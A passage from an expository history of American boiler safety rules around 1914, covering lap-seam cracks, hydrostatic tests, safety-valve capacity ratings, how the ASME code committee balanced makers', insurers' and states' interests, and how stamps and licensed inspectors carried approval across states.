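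Earlier in the boiler's life the test would have been less useful. If the steel had a strength of 55,000 psi, a plate cracked three-fifths of the way through could still have held 150 psi, by a simple calculation that ignores bending. The test would therefore have revealed the crack only after it had removed most of the boiler's safety margin. Nobody knew whether the time between that point and failure was years or weeks, so nobody could say how often to repeat the test.

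### Changing the joint

In 1914, seven years after Massachusetts passed its boiler law, ASME's code committee responded to lap-seam cracks by requiring butt joints with two straps for the lengthwise seams of any shell more than 36 inches across. The plates in a butt joint stay in one circle, so their pulls line up and the joint does not bend as a lap joint does each time the pressure rises. The code also required the ends of the plates to be curved by rolling or pressing, "not blows", which ended the hammering that Allen had blamed. Because the rules removed both the bending and the hammering, the committee did not have to decide which did more harm.

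The change also suited inspectors, who could see at a glance whether a finished boiler's seam was a lap or a butt joint. An owner or another inspector would see the same thing. Inspectors could not tell from a finished boiler how hard a workman had struck the plate years before, or see the surface where a crack might start. X-rays might have shown the cracks, but boiler inspectors had no practical way to use them on steel plate at the time.

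Straps also cover part of the plate, so a butt joint could still hide a crack, but it was less likely to develop one. It needed more steel and rivets. The owner could run the boiler at a higher pressure, because the code's double-riveted butt joint has an efficiency of 0.82, compared with about 0.74 for its double-riveted lap joint. Boilers up to 36 inches across could keep lap seams but could not run above 100 psi. At that diameter and pressure, each inch of the seam carries 1,800 pounds, roughly half the load on the seam in the example boiler.

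If an inspector found a crack along a lengthwise riveted seam in an existing boiler, the code allowed no pressure at all. He had no means of measuring how deep the crack was or how fast it was growing, and the code did not require him to judge either.

### Testing old boilers

Thousands of lap-seam boilers were already in use, and an old objection to testing them was that the extra pressure could damage a boiler that would otherwise have lasted. If rust has removed half the thickness of the example boiler's plates, the average stress at the seam is about 21,900 psi at a pressure of 112 psi, below the lowest yield point the code allowed. At 168 psi, the stress is about 32,800 psi, so the steel may stretch permanently. The boiler could pass the test without leaking, receive a new certificate, and return to work weaker than before.

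Most hydrostatic tests also miss lap-seam cracks, according to Bowditch, a curator at the Henry Ford Museum who advised owners of old steam engines. He warned that a badly done test can make the cracks worse, and he thought hammering could also miss cracks or worsen them. He trusted only X-rays and notching, which is cutting into the seam to see the covered metal. He told owners never to test above one and a half times the working pressure. His advice is modern and concerns small engines that hobbyists fire a few times a year, but the steel behaves the same way.

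For boilers already in use, the code repeated the rule that testers had to remove or clamp the safety valves. California's Industrial Accident Commission wrote its own paragraph on the pressure, which let an inspector test an existing boiler at one to one and a half times the allowed working pressure and cut the permitted overshoot from 6 percent to 2. An inspector could test the example boiler at 112 to 168 psi, with a ceiling of 171 psi including overshoot. Only an inspector with a certificate of competency could go above the working pressure. These rules reduced the risk of damage, but a test at 112 psi showed only that the boiler could hold its working pressure cold.

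California also proposed lowering the pressure of lap-seam boilers as they aged, even if no test had found a defect. Where fire or hot gases touched the shell, the factor of safety would be 5 for boilers between 15 and 20 years old and would rise by half a point every five years after that, unless conditions justified leaving it at 5. A shell the size of Grover's, with 55,000 psi steel and seams like the code's double-riveted lap joint, would be allowed 84 psi at 20 years and 70 psi at 30. Grover's boiler was 13 years old when it exploded, and the one at Rochester was four, so age alone was a rough guide to which seams had cracked.

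## How safety valves were rated and tested

Lowering the pressure limit on an old boiler protected people only if something kept the steam below that limit. The safety valve had to do this automatically, because the engineer might be away or relying on a faulty gauge. It had to open at the right pressure, which an inspector could check with a test gauge. It also had to release steam as fast as the fire could make it, but engineers long had only rough rules for this.

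### From weights to springs

In the common lever valve, a lever with a heavy ball near one end holds a disc down over an opening in the boiler. In an example from Hawkins, the ball weighs 100 pounds and hangs nine times as far from the pivot as the disc does, so it presses on the disc with 900 pounds of force. The lever and valve add 60 pounds, and the steam pushes against 8 square inches of the disc, so the forces balance at 120 psi.

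The same leverage made the valve easy to overload. A 10-pound weight on the end of the lever adds 90 pounds at the valve and raises the opening pressure by about 11 psi, so the men at Fales & Gray would not have needed much lead to overload theirs. Hawkins preferred a valve that carried its weights directly. A 4-inch valve of that kind needs more than 1,200 pounds of iron to hold 100 psi. Another 10 pounds would raise the opening pressure by less than 1 psi, so a significant overload would take enough extra iron to be easily noticed.

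Engineers used springs instead of weights on the safety valves of locomotives and ships, because the motion shook the weights. But a spring pushes back harder as the valve lifts and compresses it, so a valve could stay only slightly open while the pressure kept rising.

George Richardson, who had worked in railway repair shops and as a locomotive engineer, patented a solution in 1866. The U.S. Supreme Court explained how it worked in *Consolidated Safety-Valve Company v. Crosby Steam Gauge & Valve Company* (1885). When the steam lifts the disc, it enters a ring-shaped chamber under a lip around the disc's edge. The lip leaves a gap of only about 1/64 inch, so the steam escapes slowly and pushes up on the lip as well as the disc. The extra force overcomes the spring and the valve jumps open, which is why engineers called it a pop valve. Once the boiler's pressure has dropped a little, the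 spring begins to push the disc down, less steam reaches the chamber, and the valve snaps shut.

Earlier inventors had also given the steam a wider surface to push on, but their valves stayed open too long. Henry Waterman's let the pressure fall about 15 psi before it closed, and Charles Beyer's, set at 120 psi, let it fall 30. Richardson's, set at 100 psi, let it fall about 2½. Much of this evidence came from Richardson and from people who had made money from his valve. The rival company built valves to show that an 1848 design worked as well, but they departed from the original drawing in ways that Richardson had taught. Losing less pressure saved fuel and also made boilers safer, because an engineer who lost 30 psi every time his valve opened had a good reason to hold it shut.

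ASME's 1914 code required spring-loaded pop valves on new power boilers. Each boiler needed at least two, unless a single valve of 3 inches or less was enough. A valve that opened at 112 psi had to close again by the time the pressure fell to 106 psi. The seat and disc had to be made of a metal other than iron or steel to keep the valve from rusting shut, and each valve needed a lever so that someone could lift the disc by hand to check that it moved freely. The code also banned any stop valve between the safety valve and the boiler.

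The code was less strict about tampering. It limited each spring to pressures within 10 percent of its design pressure, so a 112 psi spring could serve from about 101 to 123 psi. But the valve rules did not require a lock or seal on the screw that compressed the spring, the one that the fireman at Pittsfield reportedly turned.

### Valves of the same size

Older rules for the size of valve an owner should buy disagreed widely. Hawkins collected several of them, and the federal steamboat inspectors adopted another in 1904. For the example boiler, with a grate of 30 square feet and an output of 7,500 pounds of steam an hour, the rules give these valve sizes.

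| Rule | Valve area needed, square inches |
| --- | --- |
| Philadelphia boiler department | 5.6 |
| Federal steamboat inspectors, 1885, pop valve | 10 |
| Federal steamboat inspectors, 1904 | 12.3 |
| Federal steamboat inspectors, 1885, lever valve | 15 |
| U.S. Navy | 37.5 |
| Rankine | 45 |

Rankine's and the Navy's rules left out the pressure, although a given opening passes far more steam at 112 psi than at 20. The Philadelphia and 1885 steamboat rules used the size of the grate, although a strong draught can burn much more coal on the same grate. All six rules also relied on the size of the opening under the disc, but the narrow slot around the disc's edge limits the flow. A 4-inch valve has an opening of about 12.6 square inches, but its disc rises only a small fraction of an inch.

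Richardson's valve company measured how much that slot varied. The Consolidated Safety Valve Company's sales catalogue, *Consolidated Pop Safety Valves* (1909), describes tests on seven makes of 4-inch valve at 200 psi. The testers screwed a thin rod into the top of each valve's spindle and connected it to a recorder that drew the valve's movement to a thousandth of an inch. The discs rose between 0.031 and 0.137 inch when the valves opened, and the slot areas ranged from 0.39 to 1.22 square inches. An inspector following the official rules would have given all seven the same rating.

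Consolidated was selling a new line of high-capacity valves, so it had a motive to make its competitors' valves look weak. It also presented its method to other engineers in an ASME paper in February 1909. Marine Review's *Safety Valves for Marine Boilers* (1909) accepted the results. It pointed out that the 1904 steamboat rule assumed a lift of 1/32 of the valve's diameter, or 0.125 inch for a 4-inch valve, and that only one of the seven makes achieved this. For one marine boiler, the old rule required a single valve of about 4½ inches, while the rule proposed after the tests required two 4-inch valves.

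### Pounds of steam per hour

The 1914 code required safety valves to keep the pressure from rising more than 6 percent above the allowed working pressure while the boiler made all the steam it could. For the example boiler, the limit was about 119 psi, where the factor of safety would still be about 4.7. If the owner set every valve lower, say at 100 psi, the limit fell to 106 psi.

To show that a valve could do this, its maker had to mark five things on the body:

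- the maker's name or trademark
- the diameter, and whether the seat was bevelled or flat
- the pressure at which the valve would open
- the lift of the disc just after it popped
- the weight of steam it would discharge, in pounds per hour

The last figure follows from the three before it. By a formula named after Napier, an opening passes steam each second equal to its area in square inches times the boiler's absolute pressure (gauge pressure plus 14.7 psi), divided by 70. The pressure outside drops out of the sum once the boiler's absolute pressure is about twice that of the air. For a disc on a 45-degree seat, the area of the slot is the circumference times the lift times 0.707. The committee took 96 percent of the result, because steam does not flow perfectly through a valve. Multiplying all this out for an hour gives

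W = 110 × P × D × L

- W is the steam discharged, in pounds per hour.
- P is the absolute pressure in psi.
- D is the diameter of the valve in inches.
- L is the lift in inches.

A 3½-inch valve with a lift of 0.11 inch at 100 psi therefore passes about 4,843 pounds an hour (the multiplier is closer to 109.7). Table 8 of the code listed these capacities for valves from 1 to 4½ inches and pressures from 15 to 300 psi.

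Consolidated had tested the same formula on valves at Barberton, Ohio. It sent all the steam from a large boiler through one valve at a time and measured the water fed into the boiler. It ran 29 tests, most of them three hours long. Based on the results, it lowered the formula's multiplier from the theoretical 114 to 105, or 92 percent. The committee's 96 percent was slightly higher, though Consolidated had tested only its own designs.

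The inspector also needed to know how much steam the boiler could make. Marine Review had complained that steamboat inspectors could not find this out, because the crew could force the fires well beyond the rate used in the calculation. The code avoided this problem by using a figure that anyone could calculate from the boiler's dimensions. It assumed 5 pounds of steam an hour for every square foot of heating surface, the metal that the fire and its gases touch, or 6 pounds in a boiler with the water inside the tubes. If the example boiler has 1,500 square feet of heating surface, its valves must discharge 7,500 pounds an hour.

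Two 3½-inch valves at 0.11-inch lift pass 9,686 pounds of steam an hour at 100 psi and slightly more at 112 psi, which is enough for this boiler. Two 3-inch valves would be barely enough, at 7,548 pounds. Neither pair would fully protect the boiler if one valve stuck shut, because even a single 3½-inch valve passes only about 5,350 pounds at 112 psi, about 70 percent of the steam the boiler makes.

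Table 8 also limited what a maker could claim. Consolidated's catalogue rated its 3½-inch valve at 5,910 pounds an hour at 100 psi, which implies a lift of about 0.14 inch. An inspector using the code would have counted only 4,843, the table's maximum for that size. This left out some real capacity, much as the stamp on a boiler plate left out any strength above the minimum, but it meant nobody had to settle whether a maker's unusually high figure was true.

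The cap did not protect against a valve that lifted less than its maker claimed. If a valve stamped with a lift of 0.11 inch opened only 0.04 inch, it would pass about 1,760 pounds, and two such valves would handle less than half of the example boiler's steam.

The table also showed a hazard that the steamboat rules did not address. Steam is less dense at low pressure, so less of it gets through the same slot. Marine Review noted that inspectors punished crews for carrying too much pressure but did nothing to stop an owner reducing it while the fires burned just as hard. If the owner of the example boiler cut its pressure to 50 psi and reset the same two valves, they would pass only 5,464 pounds of steam an hour. A state that lowered the pressure limit on an ageing boiler would have to check that the valves were still big enough.

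### Three ways to check

An owner and an inspector might still disagree about whether 5 pounds per square foot was right for a particular boiler. The code let them check the valves in any of three ways, and if the valves passed, the owner did not have to add more valves.

| Check | What the tester measures | What he takes on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accumulation test | The highest pressure reached with every other steam outlet shut and the fires forced to the maximum | That the fire was as fierce as it would ever be |
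| Fuel | The most fuel the boiler can burn in an hour | The heat in the fuel, the boiler's efficiency and the capacity marked on the valves |
| Feed water | The most water the boiler turns into steam in an hour | The capacity marked on the valves |

The accumulation test was the most direct, because it tested the boiler's own valves against its own fire. If the example boiler holds 200 cubic feet of water and makes 7,500 pounds of steam an hour, its pressure would climb from 112 to 119 psi in under half a minute with no steam escaping, so a stuck valve would show almost at once. The tester would then have to open an outlet or draw the fire promptly, because the boiler would otherwise reach its calculated bursting pressure of 564 psi in roughly a quarter of an hour.

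A mill that could not spare its boiler for this could weigh coal instead. The code assumed that 75 percent of the fuel's heat went into the steam, and that turning a pound of feed water into steam took 1,100 British thermal units (each enough to warm a pound of water by 1°F). In one of the code's examples, a boiler burning Illinois coal at 12,100 units a pound would need about 909 pounds an hour to make its 7,500 pounds of steam. The weak point was the assumed efficiency, since a boiler that put 80 percent of the heat into its steam would make 8,000 pounds from the same coal.

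Measuring the feed water avoided that assumption, because nearly all the water that goes into a steadily running boiler comes out as steam. The example boiler would use about 900 gallons an hour, which a tester could measure with a tank of known size and a clock.

The choice of methods helped people agree because all three dealt with the same quantity. An owner who thought the inspector's figure too high could weigh his coal or measure his water and get a number in the same units, without attacking the inspector's judgment. The methods had different enough sources of error that a match between two of them was good evidence. But the code required only one check, so an owner could pick whichever made his valves look best. Two of the three methods also did not test the valves themselves. They showed how much steam the boiler made, which was then compared with a figure supplied by the valve's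 maker.

### The maker's word

Under the code, a valve that met the rules carried the letters "A S M E Std" on its body. With this mark, the manufacturer guaranteed that the valve conformed to the code's details of construction. Consolidated already marked its valves in a similar way, stamping each one's capacity on a brass tag that sealed its adjustments.

Under a guarantee, the buyer could hold the maker responsible if a valve discharged less steam than promised, but he was unlikely to find out, because few owners could run a valve at full discharge and measure the steam. The code let a buyer of steel plate send his own inspector to watch the tests at the mill, but it did not require anyone outside the company to test a valve, so a careless maker could stamp the same letters as a careful one.

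This arrangement lasted about twenty years. In the mid-1930s state and city authorities began to worry about valve capacities, according to the National Board, the association of their chief inspectors. In 1935 the Board's founder, Carl Myers, hired a laboratory at Ohio State University to compare valves' marked capacities with their actual ones. Ball (2021) recalls in *Celebrating NBBI Milestones* that the university ran the steam tests at weekends.

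The tests found large differences. The National Board's accounts do not include their size or direction, and the Board now runs the certification programme that followed, so it has some interest in how the story is told. But the finding is easy to believe after the 1909 tests, in which the lift of valves of one size varied fourfold. The chief inspectors resolved that makers must prove their valves' performance by test. ASME appointed a special committee at their request, and the code later required tests of each design.

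In a later edition of the rules, ASME's *Certification of Capacity of Pressure Relief Valves*, witnessed tests have replaced the maker's word. The maker can submit three valves of one design, size and pressure setting for testing in front of an authorised observer. Each valve's capacity must fall within 5 percent of the average, and the maker may claim only 90 percent of that average. The rules still use the 1914 formula for a 45-degree seat, but one of the permitted methods caps the multiplier for imperfect flow at 0.878, compared with 0.96 in 1914, so a valve gets about 9 percent less credit at the same pressure. The edition also bans weighted-lever valves.

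Testing a design does not prove that the factory keeps building it properly, so in 1976 the code added tests of production samples. The National Board's representative now picks two valves from each maker's production every six years. If one fails, the maker must submit two more in its place, and if either of those fails, the company can lose the right to use the Board's "NB" mark on that type of valve. The laboratories are also checked, and 646 of the 53,804 tests that the Board's own laboratory ran between 1991 and 2021 were comparisons with other laboratories.

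## How engineers, manufacturers and insurers agreed on the 1914 code

ASME's first boiler rules, written in 1884, dealt only with measurement. Brennan lists them as the Code for the Conduct of Trials of Steam Boilers. A trial measured how much steam a boiler made from its coal. The results mattered to buyers, who paid for the fuel, and makers could compete on them.

Boiler trials were hard to compare because the feedwater could enter at different temperatures. For example, two boilers might each put 9,000 British thermal units (Btu) from every pound of coal into steam at 100 psi. If the first is fed water at 60°F, each pound of water needs about 1,161 Btu to become steam, so a pound of coal makes 7.8 pounds of steam. If the second is fed water at 200°F, each pound needs only 1,021 Btu, so a pound of coal makes 8.8 pounds. The second boiler looks 14 percent better, although the two are equally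 good. Engineers removed the difference by converting each result to a standard case, in which water enters at 212°F and turns to steam at the same temperature, taking about 970 Btu a pound. On that basis, both boilers make 9.3 pounds of steam per pound of coal.

Buyers and makers could accept a common method of this kind fairly easily because it did not stop anyone from building or selling a boiler. A rule about construction would make some boilers unsaleable, and ASME avoided the subject for another 27 years. ASME's *Standards and Certification Chronology* lists rules for steam-engine tests in 1902 and standard proportions for machine screws in 1907. Two states had already taken up boiler construction by the time the society did.

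### Massachusetts and Ohio

The Grover explosion of March 1905 led the Massachusetts legislature to consider bills on boilers. One was the Massachusetts Senate's *An Act To Provide For Better Protection Of Stationary Boilers Against Explosion* (1907). Another, the Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act To Require Boiler Insurance Companies To Make A Detailed Return* (1907), proposed that insurers report every inspection to the chief of the district police. The state had no such record of its own, and the insurers' inspectors had already been inside many of the boilers in Massachusetts.

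Histories give different dates for the state's Board of Boiler Rules, partly because the legislature kept returning to the subject. According to the National Board, the board resulted from two years of legislative work after the explosion, which puts it in 1907. The Massachusetts General Court then passed another law, *An Act Relative To The Operation And Inspection Of Steam Boilers* (1908). The board was certainly at work by 1909, when the Massachusetts Senate's *An Act Relative To The Data Report* (1909) dealt with a report that the board already required.

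ASME almost certainly did not assemble the board in 1906, although its history of itself says it did, because the board was a state body with legal powers. Under the present law, the Massachusetts General Court's *Board of boiler rules*, the state fire marshal appoints the board. A state inspector chairs it, and the other four members are an operating engineer and one representative each for the users, manufacturers and insurers of boilers. The original board also had five members, according to ASME's history, so the seats may have been divided this way from the start. The connection with ASME came later, when a former member of the board, the consulting engineer John A. Stevens, led ASME's own committee.

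Ohio acted after three boilers blew up together at the American Sheet and Tin Plate Company's mill in Canton on 17 May 1910, killing between fifteen and seventeen people and injuring about fifty. The company had installed the boilers only the previous autumn. Farm Collector reports that experts disagreed about the cause. One blamed the crew for reconnecting a boiler too hurriedly after a repair. He noted that the rivets had sheared while the plates stayed whole, and he ruled out low water because the plates showed no overheating. An inspector blamed low water, and thought the fireman had pumped in cold water when he saw the level falling. A third man calculated that the explosion must have taken a force of 5,143,272 pounds by adding up the strength of 248 rivets. He assumed the rivets were in good condition, so his figure could not show whether they had been.

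Steam engineers in Ohio had been asking for an inspection law for years, and two bills had failed in the session before the explosion. People also claimed that Ohio had become a dumping ground, where dealers could cover old boilers that Indiana and other states no longer allowed with paint and tar and sell them as safe. If so, each state that passed a law was making its neighbours' boilers worse.

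The two men who did most to get the Ohio law passed were W. C. Connelly, who built boilers in Columbus, and Isaac Harter Jr., who had run the boiler department of a machinery company. The legislature passed the act on 31 May 1911, and it came into force on 1 January 1912. It required a thorough internal and external inspection at least once a year, and created a Board of Boiler Rules to write the technical requirements. It exempted portable boilers used on farms, in oil and gas fields and for road building. Legislators' sympathy for owners of such boilers had helped to defeat the manufacturers' bills of the 1890s, so the exemption probably won votes.

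Ohio's board soon required butt-strapped seams on the boilers of traction engines, the wheeled steam engines that hauled loads and drove threshing machines. The rule applied from 1 July 1912, but makers could finish and sell the lap-seam boilers they had already begun. Under the act, any change affecting new boilers took effect six months after the governor approved it. This gave makers time to use up their stock but also meant they had to keep watching for the next change.

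### What separate rules cost a maker

After Massachusetts and Ohio, Michigan and other states wrote their own codes. A boiler that did not meet a state's requirements could not be used there, wherever it was made, and Cook's *A Century as a Jurisdiction* describes compliance as difficult and expensive for manufacturers. A firm that sold in several states could design a version for each, but this required separate drawings and smaller batches, and if a sale fell through, the boiler might be legal in only one state. The firm could instead build every boiler to the strictest rules, but then it would lose sales on price in states where competitors could build to looser rules.

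Inspectors and makers also had to mark each boiler to show whose rules it met. C. E. Gorton, chairman of the American Uniform Boiler Law Society, recalled a boiler with 22 stamps and joked that it would have needed an extension to fit two more. Gorton was campaigning for uniform laws, so he presumably chose the worst example he could find.

According to ASME, Edward Meier proposed a uniform code in 1911, when he was president of the society. He was also president of the Heine boiler company and had long worked on the American Boiler Manufacturers Association's specifications and its campaign for a federal commission on steamboat rules. Marine Review's *To Revise Law Relating to Marine Boilers* reports that the manufacturers took the commission proposal back to the next Congress, with Meier among those involved.

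Meier also had a maker's view of inspectors. In a report of a boiler makers' meeting, held by Maritime History of the Great Lakes, he was asked how the inspector affected their business. He replied that it depended on the man, who was a help if he was well informed and honest and otherwise "a decided hindrance". The meeting generally agreed. A maker named Bate added that people in his part of the country relied on the inspector's advice about specifications and would not know how to manage without him. A written code would make both maker and buyer less dependent on which inspector they happened to get.

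### The committee

ASME appointed its committee on 15 September 1911, with Stevens as chairman. The committee then recruited advisers to represent particular trades. The Industrial Accident Commission of the State of California reprinted the committee's letter with the code, and the signatures and list of advisers show who took part. The members, excluding the secretary, C. W. Obert, fall into these groups.

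| Interest | Committee | Advisers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boiler makers, or builders of a particular type of boiler | 3 | 8 |
| Steelmakers | 1 | 0 |
| Boiler insurers | 1 | 1 |
| Railroads | 0 | 4 |
| Boiler users | 0 | 2 |
| Engineering professors | 2 | 1 |
| Consulting engineers | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 17 |

Some of these people had already worked on the causes of explosions. Edward Miller, one of the two professors on the committee, had tested the brittle plate from Pittsfield. S. F. Jeter, the insurers' adviser, had lectured the boiler manufacturers in 1912 on the careless practices that caused explosions. Charles Huston was the steelmaker, and his industry would have to carry out the plate tests the code required.

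The makers of heating boilers and the makers of large power boilers each had several advisers. W. F. MacGregor represented the National Association of Thresher Manufacturers. It was important to include his trade because farm boilers had been the obstacle to agreement in the state legislatures. The thresher makers could still have opposed the code after taking a seat, but they would have had to explain why they had not objected in the committee.

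Nobody on either list represented the engineers and firemen who ran boilers, or the people who worked near them. No one is listed as representing a state either, although Stevens had inside knowledge of the Massachusetts board. The insurers' two representatives were each outnumbered, but an insurer was in an unusual position because his company would pay for explosions if the rules were too weak, and also if they were so strict that owners kept their old boilers.

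### From draft to report

The committee circulated a draft and met interested parties at a conference on 16 September 1914. Approvals followed that month and the next. The library record for ASME's *Report of the committee to formulate standard specifications* (1914) lists a 114-page preprint. In the published edition the rules and appendix also end on page 114, with the index after them, so the text was probably nearly final when the preprint appeared. The committee submitted its report to ASME's council on 13 February 1915, after all the advisers had approved the rules. Meier and another member, the boiler maker H. C. Meinholtz, had died by then.

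The 1914 code was narrower than the task ASME had set. In 1911 the society asked for specifications for "Steam Boilers and Other Pressure Vessels" and "for Care of Same in Service". The code covered "Stationary Boilers" and their allowed working pressures, which the committee described in its letter as a portion of its assignment. The code left out locomotives and most of the care of boilers in service.

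Narrowing the subject made agreement easier. According to ASME's history, several railroad managers had protested and wanted different inspection requirements from those for stationary boilers. Locomotives had come under federal inspection in 1911, so the committee could leave them to the federal rules. The four railroad advisers then had little reason to oppose the code. Rules for care in service would have told owners how to run their own plants, and would probably have caused more argument than rules for making new boilers.

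The rules themselves also differed from what the states had required. Two of the differences show the bargaining going in opposite directions.

- Ohio had made it illegal to build lap-seam boilers for traction engines after 1 July 1912. The 1914 code let makers of any stationary boiler up to 36 inches across keep the lap seam, provided the boiler did not run above 100 psi.
- Massachusetts had limited cast-iron boilers to 25 psi. The 1914 code limited boilers for steam heating, the usual job of a cast-iron boiler, to 15 psi.

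The first change let builders of small boilers keep the cheaper lap joint but capped the pressure at 100 psi. The code's ordinary formula would have allowed 169 psi for a 36-inch shell of 3/8-inch plate stamped 55,000 psi, with a double-riveted lap seam of efficiency 0.74. A maker who wanted more than 100 psi had to use a butt joint.

The second change tightened the rules, and it passed even though three of the advisers came from the heating-boiler trade. Makers may not have minded much, since a boiler that only warms a building needs little pressure, and firms already selling heating boilers at a few psi lost nothing from a 15 psi limit.

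### What the opponents said

The loudest opponent was John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer involved in making boilers. In 1914 he wrote to ASME protesting its support for "propaganda for state control of boiler design" and accused the society of underhanded attempts to sabotage his company and others. Other engineers and company officials thought the code was too complicated or too much like regulation, and some manufacturers objected to its limits on steam pressure.

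Parker had a point about design. A code prescribes how to make the parts already known when it is written, down to the number of straps on a seam, and a maker with an unusual boiler could find that no rule fitted it. California's orders show how a state might handle this. Anyone building a special type of boiler had to send drawings and specifications to the commission for approval. This allowed new designs, but the inventor depended on an official's judgment, while a conventional competitor only had to follow the written rules. ASME's history gives no evidence for Parker's charge of sabotage.

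ASME could truthfully answer that it had no power to control anything, since the code bound nobody until a state adopted it. This did not meet the objection, because the code made state control much more likely by giving legislators who could not have written a boiler code one that was ready to adopt. Massachusetts law came to allow for such adoption. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Duties of board of boiler rules*, the board may write its own rules or adopt those of "a recognized engineering organization".

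The objection to pressure limits was weaker for ordinary boilers, because the code's formula sets no maximum pressure. An owner who wanted 150 psi instead of 112 from the example boiler could order half-inch plate instead of 3/8-inch, as long as the maker designed a seam of the same efficiency. The shell would need about a third more steel. So the dispute was about cost, and about whether the owner or the people in the boiler room should bear the consequences of saving on plate. Small lap-seam boilers did have a maximum pressure, as the 36-inch shell shows.

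The committee dealt with cost mainly by staying close to what good makers already did. It wrote that it had considered the interests of users and manufacturers, and had set requirements that would "not entail undue hardship by departing too widely from present practice". Much of the code did follow existing practice. Its plate specification came from an existing one, and its pressure formula was already in the textbooks. The committee departed from common practice where it had a specific reason, as with lap seams on larger boilers.

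Relying on common practice was risky because it could be wrong, as it was in trusting makers' figures for safety valves. A committee with fewer makers might have asked for outside tests of valves sooner, but it might also have produced a code that no state adopted.

The committee gave boilers already in use their own part of the code, five pages long, after 81 pages on new ones. An owner could not add a better seam to a finished shell, and a rule that condemned thousands of working boilers at once would have turned their owners against the whole code. States could then decide how quickly to reduce the risk from old boilers, and Cook's table of safety factors, from about 1921, shows that their decisions differed. The limits below are for a shell the size of the example boiler's but with a double-riveted lap seam.

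| State | Factor at 12 years old | Limit | Factor at 21 years old | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missouri | 4.5 | 113 psi | 4.5 | 113 psi |
| New York | 4.5 | 113 psi | 5.5 | 92 psi |
| California | 4.75 | 107 psi | 5.5 | 92 psi |
| Massachusetts | 5.5 | 92 psi | 6 | 84 psi |

For new boilers, all nine American jurisdictions on Cook's list used a factor of safety of 5, eight of them through the ASME code and Massachusetts through its own rules. The parties had agreed on a standard for new boilers but left the states to argue over how long old ones could stay in use.

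The committee also asked ASME to appoint a permanent committee to revise the rules as engineering advanced and to meet at least once every two years to hear all interested parties. This made disliked rules easier to accept, because makers who lost an argument in 1914 could bring it back with better evidence, and would lose that chance if they walked out. Revision could be slow, as it was with the valves, and it didn't help those who had complained that the code was complicated. According to ASME, the code grew from 114 pages in its first edition to more than 16,000 by 2001.

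### Consensus or the larger firms' preference?

Uniform rules most helped firms that sold across state lines, which tended to be larger. A shop that built boilers only for its own county gained little. It had to learn the new rules, and it might now face competitors from other states who no longer had to redesign their boilers to sell there. The man who proposed the code ran a boiler company and belonged to the makers' association, and makers or builders of particular types held 11 of the 25 seats on the two committees. The unanimous approval of the advisers, who did not include Parker, is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the committee had chosen them.

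California offers a better test because people who had not written the code examined it there. In 1915 and 1916 the Industrial Accident Commission convened two groups of advisers, in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Their 19 members included boiler makers, large users such as Standard Oil, insurers and city inspectors. Six represented boilermakers, steam engineers or firemen, the workers missing from ASME's lists. The groups recommended the 1914 code with changes to ten paragraphs, all about existing installations, and left the rules for new boilers unchanged.

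The commission then held public hearings in the autumn of 1916. According to Cook, few changes followed once officials had explained the orders. The hearings may have produced one small concession. The draft exempted low-pressure boilers of up to 8 horsepower from inspection, and the orders that took effect in 1917 raised this limit to 12.

The only objection to the ASME code that Cook reports came from western boiler manufacturers, who feared that eastern firms would dominate the market. The reverse apparently happened. The largest California manufacturer built more boilers in the three years after adoption than in the previous ten, and built them 30 percent more cheaply. Building one design in quantity could explain the saving. But the three years began in 1917, when the war had raised demand for almost everything factories used, and Cook worked for the state unit that enforces the rules.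 The figures also describe the biggest firm in the state, so they are as consistent with the suspicion that the code favoured large makers as with the claim that it favoured everyone. Cook does not record how the small shops did.

The code was probably both a consensus and what the larger firms wanted. Those firms had the most to gain from a single set of rules and did most of the work of writing them. But insurers could refuse to cover a boiler and states could refuse to admit it, so the rules had to be strict enough to satisfy both. California's engineers and firemen, who had the most to lose from a weak boiler, did not ask for stricter rules on new construction.

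## How stamps and licensed inspectors carried results across states

ASME published the boiler code but could not enforce it. The code became law only where a state or city adopted it, and each could change the text first. To sell the same boiler in every state, a maker needed officials in each state to accept that it met the code, even if they had not seen it built. An official in California, for example, had to accept a boiler built in Ohio.

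### What the ASME stamp vouched for

The 1914 code dealt with this problem in four paragraphs, numbered 331 to 334 in the reprint by the Industrial Accident Commission of the State of California. The builder had to mark each boiler with ASME's official symbol, which meant that he had built it according to the code, and stamp his name and a serial number beside the symbol. The code fixed the position of the stamps for each type of boiler, so an inspector knew where to look on one he had never seen. On a horizontal fire-tube boiler they went on the front end plate, above the middle rows of tubes. The code prohibited covering them with insulation.

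The ASME stamp did not give the boiler's allowed working pressure, but an inspector could calculate it from his own measurements and the steel mill's stamp, which the builder had to leave visible. He could not see whether the builder had hammered the ends of the plates into shape, which the code banned, so he had to rely on the ASME stamp for that.

The builder applied the symbol himself, and none of the four paragraphs mentioned an inspector. According to its own chronology, ASME started its certification programme in 1915, and in March 1922 its committee gave a registration number to every company that held a stamp. The chronology dates ASME's first part in surveys and reviews of these companies to 1968, so for the first half-century somebody else had to check the builders' work.

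### California's orders

California was one of the states that supplied the missing check. According to Cook, it copied Wisconsin's way of making safety law. The legislature passed a broad statute, and a commission wrote the technical rules with help from unpaid advisers. Legislators therefore did not have to vote on technical details such as rivet spacing, and the commission could change a rule without a new law.

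The commission's draft orders of 1916 applied to every boiler installed after 1 January 1917. An inspector who held the commission's certificate of competency had to examine each boiler before installation and add his stamp to the builder's.

A boiler without its builder's ASME stamp could still enter the state if the commission and another certified inspector examined it together and its factor of safety was at least 6 instead of 5. To run at 112 psi like the example boiler, it would need plate about a fifth thicker if its seam had the same efficiency. An unstamped boiler might have been just as strong as a stamped one, but the inspectors had no way to find out how the builder had made it.

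The orders also covered some of what the code had left out about boilers in service. Owners had to report the location of their boilers every January, and most boilers needed an internal and external inspection once a year. Owners got 14 days' notice, in which they had to drain, wash and open the boiler and remove the steam gauge for testing. If insulation or brickwork hid the seams, the owner had to remove enough at the first inspection for the inspector to measure the rivets.

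After the inspection, the inspector issued a certificate stating the pressure allowed for the next year. The owner had to display it under glass in the engine or boiler room. A fireman who could read the gauge could see whether the pressure was above the limit.

### Letting insurers inspect for the state

Insurers' inspectors were already visiting many of California's boilers, and a state inspector would have repeated their work. Order 401 exempted insured boilers from the state's annual inspection, on these conditions:

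- The insurer's own rules had to agree with the state's orders.
- Its inspectors had to hold the commission's certificates of competency.
- They had to write their reports on the commission's forms and send it a copy within 21 days.
- The insurer had to tell the commission at once about any boiler on which it had refused, cancelled or discontinued insurance, with the owner's name, the location and the reasons.

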